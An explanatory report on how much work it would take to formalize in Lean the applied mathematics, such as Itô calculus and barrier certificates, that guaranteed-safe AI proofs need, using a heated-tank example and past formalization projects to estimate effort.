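# How much work it would take to formalize the applied mathematics that guaranteed-safe AI needs

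## Guaranteed-safe AI, proof assistants and the question of effort

Guaranteed-safe AI is an approach in which developers deploy an AI system only with a quantitative guarantee that it meets a stated safety requirement. In the strictest form, the guarantee is a mathematical proof that a computer can check. Proofs about physical systems draw on calculus, probability and control theory, and a computer can use a theorem from these fields only after someone has rewritten it in a language the computer can check. Much of applied mathematics has not yet been rewritten this way, and the amount of work left affects how soon such proofs could become routine.

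### The three parts of the framework

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues named the approach and divided it into three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* is a formal statement, in the world model's terms, of which outcomes are acceptable. The *verifier* provides evidence that the system meets the specification relative to the model. Ideally this evidence is a proof, but it can also be a bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges to such a bound as computation increases. Dalrymple had already proposed basing AI certification on such models and proofs in *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023), written for a British research agency.

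Each component has several levels. World models range from level 0, where the assumptions are implicit in the training data, through black-box simulators and models that human experts have audited, to models proven to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. Specifications range from none to a complete encoding of everything humans might want. Verifiers have eleven levels, and Dalrymple and colleagues count only the top three as giving strong guarantees. Ordinary testing and automated red-teaming rank lower because they can find failures but cannot rule them out.

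A safety proof is only as reliable as its world model, and the framework includes a simple formula for the effect of model error. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one-minute steps and an ε of one in a thousand, that lower bound is about 94 per cent after an hour.

Some critics think the approach will fail because of the world model and the specification. Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024) listed similar projects in *Provably Safe AI*, and one commenter, who had declined co-authorship of the 2024 framework, replied that both components pose problems that could be fatal in practice. The commenter's test case was writing a specification for a biology lab that prevents dangerous work but allows legitimate research. A library of mathematics would not answer that objection, but it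 would still be needed, because a verifier can't use even a hand-built model of a well-understood machine without theorems to apply to it.

### A tank that must stay below 80 °C

Engineers already write some safety specifications routinely, and one of the examples that Dalrymple and colleagues give is a guarantee that a controller keeps a physical system inside a safe region. Take a heated tank whose liquid must stay below 80 °C. An AI system chooses the heater power u, between 0 and 1, and a simple gate refuses any setting above 0.7. Write T for the temperature, measure time in minutes, and put the tank in a room at 20 °C. With numbers invented for illustration, the world model is one differential equation:

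dT/dt = −0.1 (T − 20) + 8u

The liquid loses heat in proportion to how far its temperature is above the room's, and the heater at full power adds 8 degrees a minute. The tank would settle at 100 °C at full power and at 76 °C at the permitted maximum of 0.7 of full power.

The proof of safety cites Grönwall's inequality, a theorem that turns a bound on a function's rate of change into a bound on the function itself. Here it yields

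T(t) ≤ T(0) e^(−0.1t) + 76 (1 − e^(−0.1t)),

a weighted average of the starting temperature and 76. A tank that starts at or below 76 °C therefore never gets hotter than that, whatever the AI system does behind the gate. A careful proof also cites the Picard–Lindelöf theorem, which guarantees that the equation has a solution. Without it, the safety theorem might hold only because no temperature curve satisfies its assumptions.

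Draughts and uneven mixing push a real tank off this curve. The standard noise model adds a term driven by Brownian motion W, a continuous random path whose increments are independent and normally distributed:

dT = [−0.1 (T − 20) + 8u] dt + 0.1 dW

Noise of this kind can in principle push the temperature past any limit, so the specification has to be probabilistic. For example, it could require that the chance of reaching 80 °C within an hour stay below 5 per cent.

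The usual tool is a barrier certificate. Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, describe it as a function on the system's states with a level set that separates the unsafe region from the system's trajectories, up to some probability. The main alternative is to cut the state space into cells, whose number grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) gives the bound for systems that move in discrete steps. If a non-negative function B is at most γ at the start and at least 1 in the unsafe region, and its expected value rises by at most c per step, then the probability of reaching the unsafe region within H steps is at most γ + cH.

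If the tank starts at 76 °C with the heater held at 0.7, one choice of B is ((T − 76)/4)², which is 0 at the start and 1 at 80 °C. Itô's formula, the chain rule of stochastic calculus, gives the expected growth of B per minute as (0.01 − 0.2 (T − 76)²)/16, which is at most 0.000625. Over 60 minutes the bound is therefore 3.75 per cent, and the tank passes. The true chance is far smaller, since the temperature in this model typically strays by about 0.2 degrees, and a better choice of B would tighten the bound. At exactly 76 °C the expected value of B rises, because the temperature can only move away. *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions* (2019), which treats continuous-time equations like this one, allows such a rise because forbidding it is overly restrictive.

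The proof for the noisy case thus rests on Itô's formula and a maximal inequality, which bounds the probability that a random quantity ever reaches a given level. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026) proves a converse, that under regularity conditions a polynomial certificate exists whenever a system is safe with some margin. The argument starts from a partial differential equation for the safety probability. A formal proof that a certificate exists would require formalizing the theory of that equation, which is unnecessary if one already has a certificate.

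### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is software, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq, in which people write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language. A small program at its core, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms. Formalization means rewriting a mathematical text in this form, and autoformalization means having an AI system do the rewriting. In ordinary language, the theorem about the noise-free tank takes two lines:

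> If the tank starts at 76 °C or below and the heater never runs above 70 per cent,
> then the temperature always stays below 80 °C.

A Lean version looks like this:

```lean
theorem tank_stays_cool (T u : ℝ → ℝ)
    (start : T 0 ≤ 76)
    (cap : ∀ t : ℝ, 0 ≤ t → u t ≤ 0.7)
    (cont : ContinuousOn T (Set.Ici 0))
    (heat : ∀ t : ℝ, 0 ≤ t →
      HasDerivWithinAt T (-0.1 * (T t - 20) + 8 * u t) (Set.Ici t) t) :
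    ∀ t : ℝ, 0 ≤ t → T t < 80 := by
  sorry
```

Unlike the sentence, the formal statement specifies that the temperature is continuous and that the heat equation governs its rate of change looking forward in time, so the heater may switch abruptly. The word `sorry` takes the place of the proof, and Lean accepts the file with a warning.

Once a real proof replaces `sorry`, the kernel can certify that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that 0.1 is the right cooling rate for a particular tank or that `HasDerivWithinAt` matches a calculus textbook's definition of a one-sided derivative. People still have to judge *faithfulness*, which is whether a formal definition or statement has the intended meaning of its informal source. In *Introduction to Mathlib*, Rothgang (2026) likewise argues that reviewers of papers with certified proofs would still have to examine the definitions.

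Checking the proofs takes very little time. Lean kernel arena's *Test "mathlib"* times independent checkers on the whole of Mathlib, the main community library of formalized mathematics for Lean, and the fastest finishes in 63 seconds. Nearly all the work is in writing the material and making sure it correctly states what was intended.

### Why a missing definition stops work sooner than a missing proof

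With a library, someone writing a proof about the tank can import the real numbers, derivatives and exponentials and write only what is new, instead of first having to construct the real numbers. In August 2026, Rothgang counted 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions in Mathlib, many of them generated automatically, and 770 contributors. Its maintainers keep it as a single library because any two parts of mathematics may turn out to be useful together, and those parts then have to be compatible.

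Mathlib already has the main theorems for the noise-free tank. Its *Grönwall's inequality* includes a version for real-valued functions that gives the bound above when the growth constant is −0.1, and its *Existence and uniqueness of solutions to ODEs* includes Picard–Lindelöf. If the proof of Picard–Lindelöf were missing, someone could still state the theorem, write `sorry` in place of the proof and continue with the tank, while a colleague supplied the proof later.

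A missing definition can't be worked around in this way. Lean rejects any statement that contains an undefined term, so nobody can state the theorems that use it, let alone divide up their proofs. Until recently, the noisy tank proof was held up because the Itô integral had no definition in Lean. The tank's noise has constant strength, so its equation can be written with Brownian motion alone. Degenne, Ledvinka, Marion and Pfaffelhuber constructed Brownian motion in Lean in *Formalization of Brownian motion in Lean* (2025). But the next line of the proof applies Itô's formula to B, which produces an integral of T − 76 against dW, and writing that line requires a definition of the Itô integral. *A Machine-Checked Itô Calculus for Brownian Motion* (Coelho, 2026) supplied one in June 2026, with about 40 definitions and 250 theorems in roughly 7,900 lines. Coelho had searched the Isabelle, Lean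 and Coq (now Rocq) collections and found no earlier version.

Even then, the available theorems did not quite fit the proof. Coelho's formula covers functions with bounded derivatives, which excludes x², and the tank's certificate is a square. Coelho's larger library, described in *A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4* (2026), gets round this with a product rule for a wider class of random processes. Using the same process for both factors gives the line the tank's proof requires. Mathlib's *Optional stopping theorem (fair game theorem)* includes a maximal inequality for discrete time, but the tank runs in continuous time.

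A crude substitute for a missing definition lets work continue, but repairing it later may take longer than the delay it avoided. Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, ran AI agents on 26 textbooks and found that some replaced a hard concept, such as a manifold, with an oversimplified definition. The error then spread to many statements that depended on it.

### The question, and four units for answering it

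The question is how much work it would take to add the *applied gap* to Lean's libraries as they stand in late 2026. The applied gap is the applied mathematics that safety proofs would use and that formal libraries do not yet hold in usable form. The added definitions and theorems must be faithful, and other proofs must be able to build on them. The work does not include modelling a particular plant, writing its specification or finding its safety proof. The size of the gap is uncertain. Rammal and colleagues name partial differential equations among Mathlib's large holes, while Goldhaber and Omohundro would like every engineering discipline codified down to fundamental physics. The answer also depends on the choice of proof assistant, because work done in one does not automatically carry over to another. *Size of lean/mathlib* (Huch, 2025) lists eight proof assistants with libraries of more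 than a million non-empty lines.

People estimate formalization work in lines of code, person-years, money or calendar time, and often switch between these measures as if the conversion rates were fixed.

Lines of code are a loose measure of the finished product, not of the work that went into it. Van Doorn (2025), in *2 million*, announced that Mathlib had reached two million lines. Within the hour, another user counted 1.25 million in the main directories, excluding blank lines and comments. The file that the Lean kernel arena feeds to its checkers, a later export of Mathlib with every step made explicit, has 112.1 million lines. Work can also lower the count, as when a mathematician spends a month replacing a clumsy proof with a shorter one.

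Public records seldom include the number of person-years a project took, each being the work one person does in a year of full-time employment. According to Rothgang, 28 contributors wrote 35,000 to 40,000 lines to formalize Carleson's theorem, a hard result about Fourier series. The project ran from June 2024 to August 2025, according to Lean FRO's *About*, the history kept by the non-profit that develops Lean. These figures are consistent with about 33 person-years of work if all 28 worked full time throughout, or with two to three if each worked three hours a week.

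For AI systems the corresponding unit is the token, the fragment of text suppliers use to charge for what a model reads and writes. The number of tokens used is a poor guide to the number of lines produced. Rammal and colleagues used 975 million tokens on a statistics text and got 31,715 lines. A text on elliptic curves took 11,058 million tokens and gave 22,316 lines, about sixteen times as many tokens per line. The bill can also change when the token count doesn't, since a supplier that halves its price halves the bill for an identical run. Token counts also leave out the hours people spend reading definitions to check that they are faithful.

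Calendar time depends on how much of the work can be done in parallel. In a trial on one combinatorics book, Rammal and colleagues had one, three or five agents race on each task. After four hours the single-agent version had finished 44 per cent of its targets, and the other two had finished roughly 62 to 68 per cent. The multi-agent versions also got further on small token budgets, so in that trial the extra speed did not require more tokens. But extra agents help only where tasks are independent, and Coelho's integral could not be formalized before the Brownian motion it integrates against. Review also limits speed, because Mathlib has 28 maintainers with the authority to accept contributions, and spending more on tokens does not give them more time.

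## Estimates from the length of texts

One way to estimate the work of formalizing a library of mathematics is to count its pages, multiply by the ratio of formal to ordinary length, and multiply again by the time people need to write each unit of formal text. Freek Wiedijk, a computer scientist at Nijmegen, used this method to estimate that an undergraduate library would take 140 person-years. The method assumes that the ratio is the same for all mathematics. It is fairly stable in short texts that people chose for formalization, but it varies several hundredfold between large projects, mainly because a page of mathematics can depend on any number of other pages that nobody has formalized yet.

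### The loss factor

The idea comes from Automath, an early language for computer-checked mathematics that the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn conceived in 1966. He explained in *A Survey of the Project Automath* (1980) that Automath's purpose was to let people write entire theories so precisely that a machine could verify them by formal operations on the text. L. S. van Benthem Jutting translated into Automath the whole of Edmund Landau's *Grundlagen der Analysis*, a book that develops the laws of arithmetic up to the complex numbers.

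De Bruijn concluded from such experiments that formal text was longer than "very meticulous" ordinary mathematics by a "loss factor" of perhaps 10 or 20, and that the factor stayed the same from the beginning of a book to the end. He thought that better abbreviations could reduce it. The factor's constancy matters more than its size for estimating work, because if late chapters take no more work per page than early ones, a few sample pages are enough to estimate the work for a whole library. Paulson (2021), in *NG de Bruijn and AUTOMATH*, traces the word "factor" to this constancy.

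Landau's book was a favourable case, however. It keeps to a steady level of detail and presupposes no other mathematical theory, so Jutting didn't have to formalize any other book first.

Wiedijk made the loss factor measurable and named it after de Bruijn. The *de Bruijn factor* is the size of the formal text divided by the size of the informal text, which is written in TeX, the typesetting language of mathematics. Both files are first compressed with gzip. Wiedijk explains in *The De Bruijn Factor* that raw file sizes depend too much on arbitrary choices of notation. For example, the TeX command for a double arrow takes 15 characters, while a proof assistant may use the three characters `<=>`. Compression removes most of these differences.

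For Landau's book, 189 kilobytes of TeX became 736 kilobytes of Automath, a ratio of 3.9, or 3.7 after compression. Both ratios are far below de Bruijn's 10 or 20, so compression does not explain the difference between his figures and Wiedijk's. Wiedijk concluded that formal and informal files generally compress about equally well, but in one of his three examples, four pages on continuous lattices, compression reduced the ratio from 6.7 to 4.1.

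Wiedijk's web page *The "de Bruijn factor"* (2012) lists ten measurements on nine texts. Six of them lie between 3.1 and 4.1, and they come from three proof assistants (Automath, Mizar and HOL) and from subjects as different as arithmetic and topology. The other four are scattered:

- A page of number theory came out at 0.44, so the formal version was less than half as long as the original.
- A proof about orderings of multisets came out at 1.3 in HOL and 1.1 in Isar, the proof language of Isabelle.
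- A page of topological analysis came out at 8.8.

The largest value is 20 times the smallest, and four of the nine texts are only a page long.

Wiedijk suspected that the factors cluster around four because people generally pick texts whose difficulty suits their system. The factor depends on how much detail the original text gives and how much the proof assistant can fill in, and the two can offset each other. Mizar is a higher-level system than Automath, but the computer science paper that Mizar users translated was much terser than Landau's text, so its factor was 3.1, not much better than Automath's 3.7. If Wiedijk is right, the figure of four is a poor guide for safety proofs, because someone who needs a particular theorem about stochastic processes cannot swap it for a more convenient one.

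Later measurements show a similar spread. *Formalising New Mathematics in Isabelle* (2025) reports a factor of 5.6 for a recent result in Ramsey theory and takes the high value as a sign of the work's difficulty. In *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL* (2026), the factor is below 1, even though 53 of the 240 lines prove steps that the original paper left out. The 2026 paper attributes the low factor to earlier work that had already added the preliminaries to the library and to Sledgehammer, Isabelle's automatic proof search, which handled much of the detail. It also calls a factor of 4 typical and 10 not unusual.

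### Wiedijk's budget of 140 person-years

In a companion note, Wiedijk, in *Estimating the Cost of a Standard Library for a Mathematical Proof Checker*, asked how much work would produce a library good enough for people to start formalizing mathematics routinely. He modelled the calculation on Drake's equation, which multiplies a string of guesses to estimate the number of alien civilizations:

12 subjects × 400 pages × 3 kilobytes a page × 4 × 2.5 person-years a megabyte ≈ 140 person-years

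Wiedijk thought the library should contain what working mathematicians take for granted, which he approximated with the undergraduate curriculum. The six Dutch universities that offered mathematics all taught nearly the same 12 subjects. The list includes differential equations, integration and probability theory, all of which safety proofs need, but not stochastic calculus or control theory.

He guessed that a thorough textbook has about 400 pages, with 3 kilobytes of text per page. That makes 1.2 megabytes per book and about 14 megabytes for all 12.

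**The de Bruijn factor.** Multiplying by 4 gives about 56 megabytes of formal text. The factor of 4 was measured on compressed files but is applied here to uncompressed text, which is valid only if formal and informal text compress equally well. Using the uncompressed ratio for continuous lattices would make the total two thirds higher.

The figure of 2.5 person-years per megabyte is the midpoint of two recorded rates. A project in Nijmegen formalized the fundamental theorem of algebra, which says that every non-constant polynomial has a complex root, and produced one megabyte in about three person-years. The other rate comes from the library of Mizar, where an average article had 70 kilobytes and took about a month to write, or a month and a half with later revisions. A megabyte holds between 14 and 15 such articles, so it took nearly two person-years with revisions.

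Each textbook would thus take about 12 person-years, which Wiedijk equated with six doctoral students each spending two years on formalizing. At 250 working days a year, that is about seven days a page.

Mathlib has since grown past the size Wiedijk planned for. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) puts it at roughly 2.2 million lines. Assuming an average of 50 bytes a line, that is about 105 megabytes, nearly twice Wiedijk's 56 megabytes. At his rate it would have taken about 260 person-years, or 210 if the average line has only 40 bytes. These figures are calculated from file size, not from records of hours worked, but they are plausible. Work on Mathlib began in 2017, so 260 person-years would mean about 30 people working full time throughout, or four months of full-time work from each of the 770 contributors Rothgang counted.

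Although Mathlib has twice the planned volume, it still has a gap in partial differential equations, and it includes a good deal of graduate material that was never in Wiedijk's plan. He had noticed the same pattern in Mizar, whose library had taken around 90 person-years and already had 700 articles (about 48 megabytes), most of them on topics outside the undergraduate list. Wiedijk's equation estimates the work of systematically translating chosen textbooks, but contributors to both libraries wrote about what interested them.

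### What a textbook takes for granted

Wiedijk also gave a strong early counterexample to his own method. The Jordan curve theorem says that a closed curve in the plane that does not cross itself divides the plane into an inside and an outside. A textbook on complex analysis, one of the 12 subjects, probably covers it in a few lines. When Wiedijk wrote, Mizar users had been formalizing it since 1992 and had written about 30 articles without finishing. He estimated that they had spent around four person-years, a third of what he estimated for an entire textbook. He added that they would probably have finished by then with a more abstract proof, so the choice of proof accounts for part of the work.

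Thomas Hales later became the first person to complete a computer verification of the theorem, according to a news article in *Science*. In the same article, Hales suggested that once people could check a page a day, it would make sense to put 100,000 pages of mathematics into a proof assistant. This would take 400 person-years at that speed, or about 2,900 at the pace in Wiedijk's budget. Any theorem like Jordan's that had been left out of those pages would add to that total.

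A second kind of missing text is harder to notice because no mathematician would think to write it down. In *de Bruijn factor of Lean?*, Buzzard, Carneiro and colleagues (2020) discussed whether anyone could measure the factor for Lean. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, objected that a formalization in the style of Mathlib may contain a lot of supporting code that appears in no book. When contributors define a new object, they also prove dozens of small facts about it so that later users can work with it. A formalization may also draw on several books, and Buzzard thought the factor might differ between branches of mathematics.

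Mario Carneiro replied that supporting code should generally not count unless the informal text contains it too. Another participant then measured a short self-contained Lean proof and got a ratio of 5.12, or 3.42 without comments. Carneiro's rule makes sense for comparing proof assistants because it puts the same content on both sides of the ratio. But a budget based on it would omit the work of writing supporting code, and providing reusable supporting code is much of a library's purpose.

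*A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (2026) compares the paper that proved the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a result in combinatorics, with its Lean version. The paper has 17 labelled statements, such as theorems and lemmas, while the Lean version has at least 910 declarations (named definitions and theorems). Adding the paper's 67 numbered formulae and its 15 to 20 definitions in running prose to the 17 still leaves about nine Lean declarations for each item in the paper.

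In the applied gap, a single line of the noisy tank's proof had to wait for Coelho's 7,900 lines of Lean.

### Lines per page in four projects

Large projects show how much the omissions can change the ratio. Their reports usually give lines of code and pages instead of compressed file sizes, so the comparison below uses lines per page.

The odd-order theorem says that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable, meaning it can be built up from commutative groups. Gonthier, Asperti and colleagues formalized it in Rocq over six years (*A Machine-Checked Proof of the Odd Order Theorem*). Blanqui (2018), in *blow-up factor*, quotes their figures of roughly 250 pages in two books and about 40,000 lines of code, or 160 lines per page. The two books have 328 pages in full, which gives 124 lines per page. Neither ratio includes the libraries on group theory, linear algebra and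 Galois theory that the team had to write first.

Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta had AI agents formalize a graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics. The agents wrote about 130,000 lines of Lean for about 500 pages, or about 260 lines a page. The team chose the book partly because Mathlib already contained everything needed to start on it and because it relied on few outside results.

The sphere packing problem is to find the densest arrangement of equal balls. According to *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (2026), Hariharan and Viazovska launched a project in March 2024 to formalize Viazovska's solution in eight dimensions, and people and an AI system called Gauss completed the proof together. Gloeckle and colleagues report that Gauss formalized 40 pages of research articles, covering dimensions 8 and 24, in 200,000 lines, or 5,000 lines a page.

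Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude models wrote a complete Lean proof of 13 million lines in August 2026. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages, so the Lean proof has about 100,000 lines for each page of his.

| Project | Pages | Lines | Lines per page | Prerequisites |
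|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-order theorem, two books only | 250 | 40,000 | 160 | In libraries that the count leaves out |
| Algebraic combinatorics textbook | 500 | 130,000 | 260 | Mostly in Mathlib already |
| Sphere packing, dimensions 8 and 24 | 40 | 200,000 | 5,000 | Partly written during the project |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 129 | 13,000,000 | 100,000 | Mostly written during the project |

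The highest ratio is more than 600 times the lowest, mainly because the counts include different things. *FormaTheoria* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the odd-order project at about 150,000 lines, counting its libraries. Including the libraries raises the project's ratio from 160 to 600.

For Fermat's Last Theorem, the 129 pages are the wrong denominator, because Wiles could cite deep theorems by Mazur, by Langlands and Tunnell, and by Ribet. Almost none of this was in Mathlib, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how Claude had to prove each theorem in the special cases that the argument needs. The agents also followed a later exposition by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor rather than Wiles's own text. Buzzard, who leads a human project to formalize the theorem, writes in Xena's *FLT* (2026) of "thousands of pages of the literature". If the true figure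 were 3,000 pages, a number picked only for illustration, the ratio would drop from 100,000 lines a page to about 4,300.

Gloeckle and colleagues conclude that formalizing a new paper can take a near-constant amount of work per page only once the mathematics it depends on (its "unformalized dependency tree") has been formalized. They estimate that the shared groundwork for most of modern research would fill 1,000 to 10,000 textbooks. Wiedijk, who aimed only at undergraduate mathematics, allowed for 12.

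A simple formula expresses the idea:

lines = k × (p + q)

Here p is the number of pages in the target text, q is the number of pages of prerequisites that no available library contains, and k is the number of lines it takes to formalize each page. De Bruijn claimed that k is constant. Landau's book has a q of zero, as does any text whose prerequisites are already in the library.

The length of a finished project gives only the product of k and q. Sphere packing's 200,000 lines could be 770 pages at 260 lines each, with nearly all the work going into prerequisites, or 47 pages at 4,300 lines each, with almost none. The combinatorics rate of 260 lines a page also can't be the right k for every AI project, because at that rate the Fermat proof would correspond to 50,000 pages, far more than Buzzard's "thousands". Separating k from q requires a case where two groups formalized the same pages.

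Page counts also leave out computation. Chow (2016), in *Talk on Formal Verification*, points out that the informal proof of a major theorem may now include hundreds of hours of computer time. Someone who formalizes such a proof has to make the calculation checkable too, however short the paper is.

### One theorem formalized twice

Nie and colleagues used AI agents to formalize a large body of finite-group theory in Lean, including the odd-order theorem, from the same two books that Gonthier's team had used for its Rocq proof. The Lean proof has 626,021 lines, about fifteen times as many as the 40,549 in the Rocq proof.

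Part of the difference may come from how lines are counted. Rocq's Mathematical Components library contains extensive finite-group theory, much of it developed for this proof, so lines that count as library code in Rocq may count as project code in Lean. Comparing the Lean proof with the 150,000 lines of the Rocq project and its libraries lowers the ratio to about four, though that leaves out whatever the Lean proof took from Mathlib. Nie and colleagues also point to Rocq's terse proof language and to the possibility that the agents wrote helper lemmas a human maintainer would have merged. They warn against reading the line counts as a measure of labour.

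Their figures for each section of the books can be used to test directly de Bruijn's claim that the factor does not grow as a book goes on. The table below splits each book roughly in half and shows the lines per page for each half, calculated here from their counts, with one appendix left out.

| Part of the source | Pages | Rocq lines per page | Lean lines per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Glauberman, sections 1–8 | 63 | 126 | 1,100 |
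| Bender and Glauberman, sections 9–16 | 71 | 163 | 1,800 |
| Peterfalvi, Part I, sections 1–7 | 37 | 223 | 2,800 |
| Peterfalvi, Part I, sections 8–14 | 49 | 216 | 5,500 |

De Bruijn claimed that the ratio of formal to informal length stays constant through a book, and this is nearly true of the human version. The ratio rises by 29 per cent in the second half of one book and falls by 3 per cent in the other. In the AI version, it rises by 62 per cent and 97 per cent respectively.

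One likely cause is that the agents kept repackaging earlier results. For section 13 of Peterfalvi's book, they wrote 21 files that combine material from seven sections, with many small lemmas that only translate one form of a statement into another. People who maintain a project tend to revise the early result so that later chapters can use it directly. If this explanation is correct, better tidying by the agents would lower k, and the present line counts overstate how much formal text the mathematics needs. The Fermat code also suggests that line counts are inflated, since about 2.5 million of its 13 million lines are generated boilerplate and about 7 per cent of the rest came from failed early attempts.

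Even within the AI version, page counts predict line counts only loosely. Across 46 sections and appendices, Nie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.47 between the two, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. The correlation is 0.70 for Bender and Glauberman alone and 0.74 for Peterfalvi alone. One eight-page section came to 4,009 lines and another to 73,314.

The amount of existing library code a section relied on was almost uncorrelated with its length (correlation −0.12). One single-page section drew on about 2,300 lines of Mathlib and another on about 98,000. So nobody can infer q from the length of the target text, and for the applied gap, someone has to list the missing prerequisites one by one.

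The last term in Wiedijk's equation, 2.5 person-years per megabyte, is the least accurate. It describes people writing formal text by hand. At 50 bytes a line, the Fermat proof is about 620 megabytes, which would take 1,550 person-years at Wiedijk's rate, but Claude wrote it in 11 days.

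## Estimates from the records of human projects

Wiedijk's rate of 2.5 person-years per megabyte came from one Dutch project and the Mizar library. People have since finished much larger formalizations, which should give a better estimate, but few have a recorded figure for person-years. Two that do produced roughly 10,000 and 25,000 lines per person-year. One author who noted his start and finish dates wrote several small proofs much faster, but expected two others to take months because the libraries lacked the background they needed.

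### Seven projects, two person-year figures

The table below covers six theorems and one piece of software. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. The prime number theorem describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers. The Liquid Tensor Experiment checked a theorem in condensed mathematics, a recent blend of algebra and topology. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He and colleagues, 2026) gives only durations for these three. *Papers with computer-checked proofs* (Bernstein, 2025) quotes the numbers of authors and lines for the odd-order theorem. The figures for Carleson's theorem come from Rothgang's count. The software is seL4, an operating-system kernel described in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues). A dash marks a figure missing from these sources.

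| Project | People | Elapsed time | Person-years | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem | — | 5 years from 2000 | — | — |
| Prime number theorem | — | 1.5 years | — | — |
| Odd-order theorem | 15 authors | 6 years from 2006 | — | over 150,000 |
| Kepler conjecture | 22 authors | 11.6 years from January 2003 | about 20 | about 500,000 |
| Liquid Tensor Experiment | — | 1.5 years from 2020 | — | — |
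| Carleson's theorem | 28 contributors | 14 months from June 2024 | — | 35,000–40,000 |
| seL4, first proof | — | 4 years from 2005 | about 20 | over 200,000 |

The dates and line counts are rounded measurements. The person-year figures are less certain, since the one for the Kepler conjecture is a retrospective estimate and the one for seL4 is approximate.

Multiplying people by years greatly overestimates the work. The Kepler proof had 22 authors. If all of them had worked on it full time from start to finish, they would have spent 255 person-years, about 13 times the estimated 20. On average, each therefore gave it about 8 per cent of their working time over those years. At the same share, the odd-order theorem would have taken about 7 person-years. The share may differ, however, because a small team of employed researchers probably works more intensively than a loose international group.

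Counting lines gives a second estimate of the work. The Kepler project produced about 25,000 lines per person-year and seL4 about 10,000, while Wiedijk's rate is equivalent to roughly 8,000 if a line has 50 bytes. At the Kepler and seL4 rates, the odd-order theorem would have taken between 6 and 15 person-years, and Mathlib's 2.2 million lines between 90 and 220. Wiedijk's rate gives an overlapping range for Mathlib, 210 to 260 person-years. The overlap is mildly reassuring, but applying one project's rate to another assumes that a line takes the same work in both, and Bernstein's timings are strong evidence that it doesn't.

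### What the Kepler estimate includes

The Kepler conjecture says that no packing of equal balls is denser than the pyramid used to stack cannonballs, which fills about 74 per cent of space. Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in 1998 that relied on long computer calculations, and a panel of twelve referees eventually gave up on checking it. Hales responded by organizing a formal proof, mostly in the proof assistant HOL Light. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2017) is the official account.

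The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture is one of the few projects with a forecast to compare against the outcome. According to Science, Hales expected in about 2005 that the work would take about seven more years. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, the official account, gives 10 August 2014 as the completion date, so it took nine to ten more years. An overrun of about a third is modest by the standards of large projects. However, Hales replaced much of the proof along the way, so the forecast and the outcome are for different tasks.

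Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, a later retrospective, that the original argument grew to nearly 600 pages as he prepared it for formalization, and that he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal introduced a simpler way of dividing up the space around the balls. Hales rebuilt the proof on Marchal's idea, which shortened the text but lengthened the computer calculations. Each week he asked himself whether revising the mathematics or formalizing the existing version would help more, and until shortly before the end he always concluded that revising would. The 20 person-years therefore probably include a good deal of mathematical research.

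The elapsed time is also a poor guide to the work because major work on the main text began only in 2008, five years into the project, when American research funding arrived. Hales and colleagues credit a 2009 conference in Hanoi with turning the project into a large international collaboration.

Hales writes that the team stated most lemmas in the narrowest form that would serve, except in the libraries John Harrison contributed on subjects such as multivariate calculus, measure theory and convex sets. The team also avoided matrices and integration on curved surfaces altogether. This was sensible for proving one theorem, but a library of applied mathematics would need the general versions, which take longer to write, so the project's rate would probably underestimate the work. Hales thinks reorganizing the code for other uses would still improve it.

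The project also had to make its computations checkable. About a thousand inequalities each had to hold at every point of a box, usually in six dimensions or fewer. Alexey Solovyev wrote a tool that proves such inequalities inside HOL Light, and a full run takes about 5,000 hours of processor time. Verifying a barrier certificate for a physical system also means proving inequalities over a region, so this part of the work is closer to safety proofs than the geometry is. The tool can be used separately from the Kepler proof, but only in HOL Light.

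### A page a week or a page a day

Experts have also offered rates per page, which avoid the problem of uneven lines. Bernstein quotes two. In 2008, Hales gave the standard benchmark as one week to formalize a page of textbook mathematics, or 150 dollars at an outsourced wage. In 2014, Jeremy Avigad and John Harrison wrote that an expert could formalize half a page to a page in a day.

Other estimates from the same period are close to Hales's. Wiedijk wrote that he always tells people a textbook page takes about a week to formalize "without doing much else". Neumaier (2014) replied in *Formal verification*, a post to a mailing list for the foundations of mathematics, with an estimate of about 40 hours a page, compared with one hour to typeset it. All of these estimates are rules of thumb, given without a log of hours.

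A week is five working days, so Hales's figure is 2.5 to 5 times that of Avigad and Harrison. Much of the difference comes from the conditions each estimate assumes. Avigad and Harrison described an expert "in the most ideal circumstances", with a long day and no interruptions, and warned that formalizers often have to stop and fill elementary gaps in the library. Hales's benchmark is for finishing a page, whoever does it. Both estimates can fit the same page if formalizing it takes two good days and missing lemmas, an awkward definition and a misreading of the source take three more.

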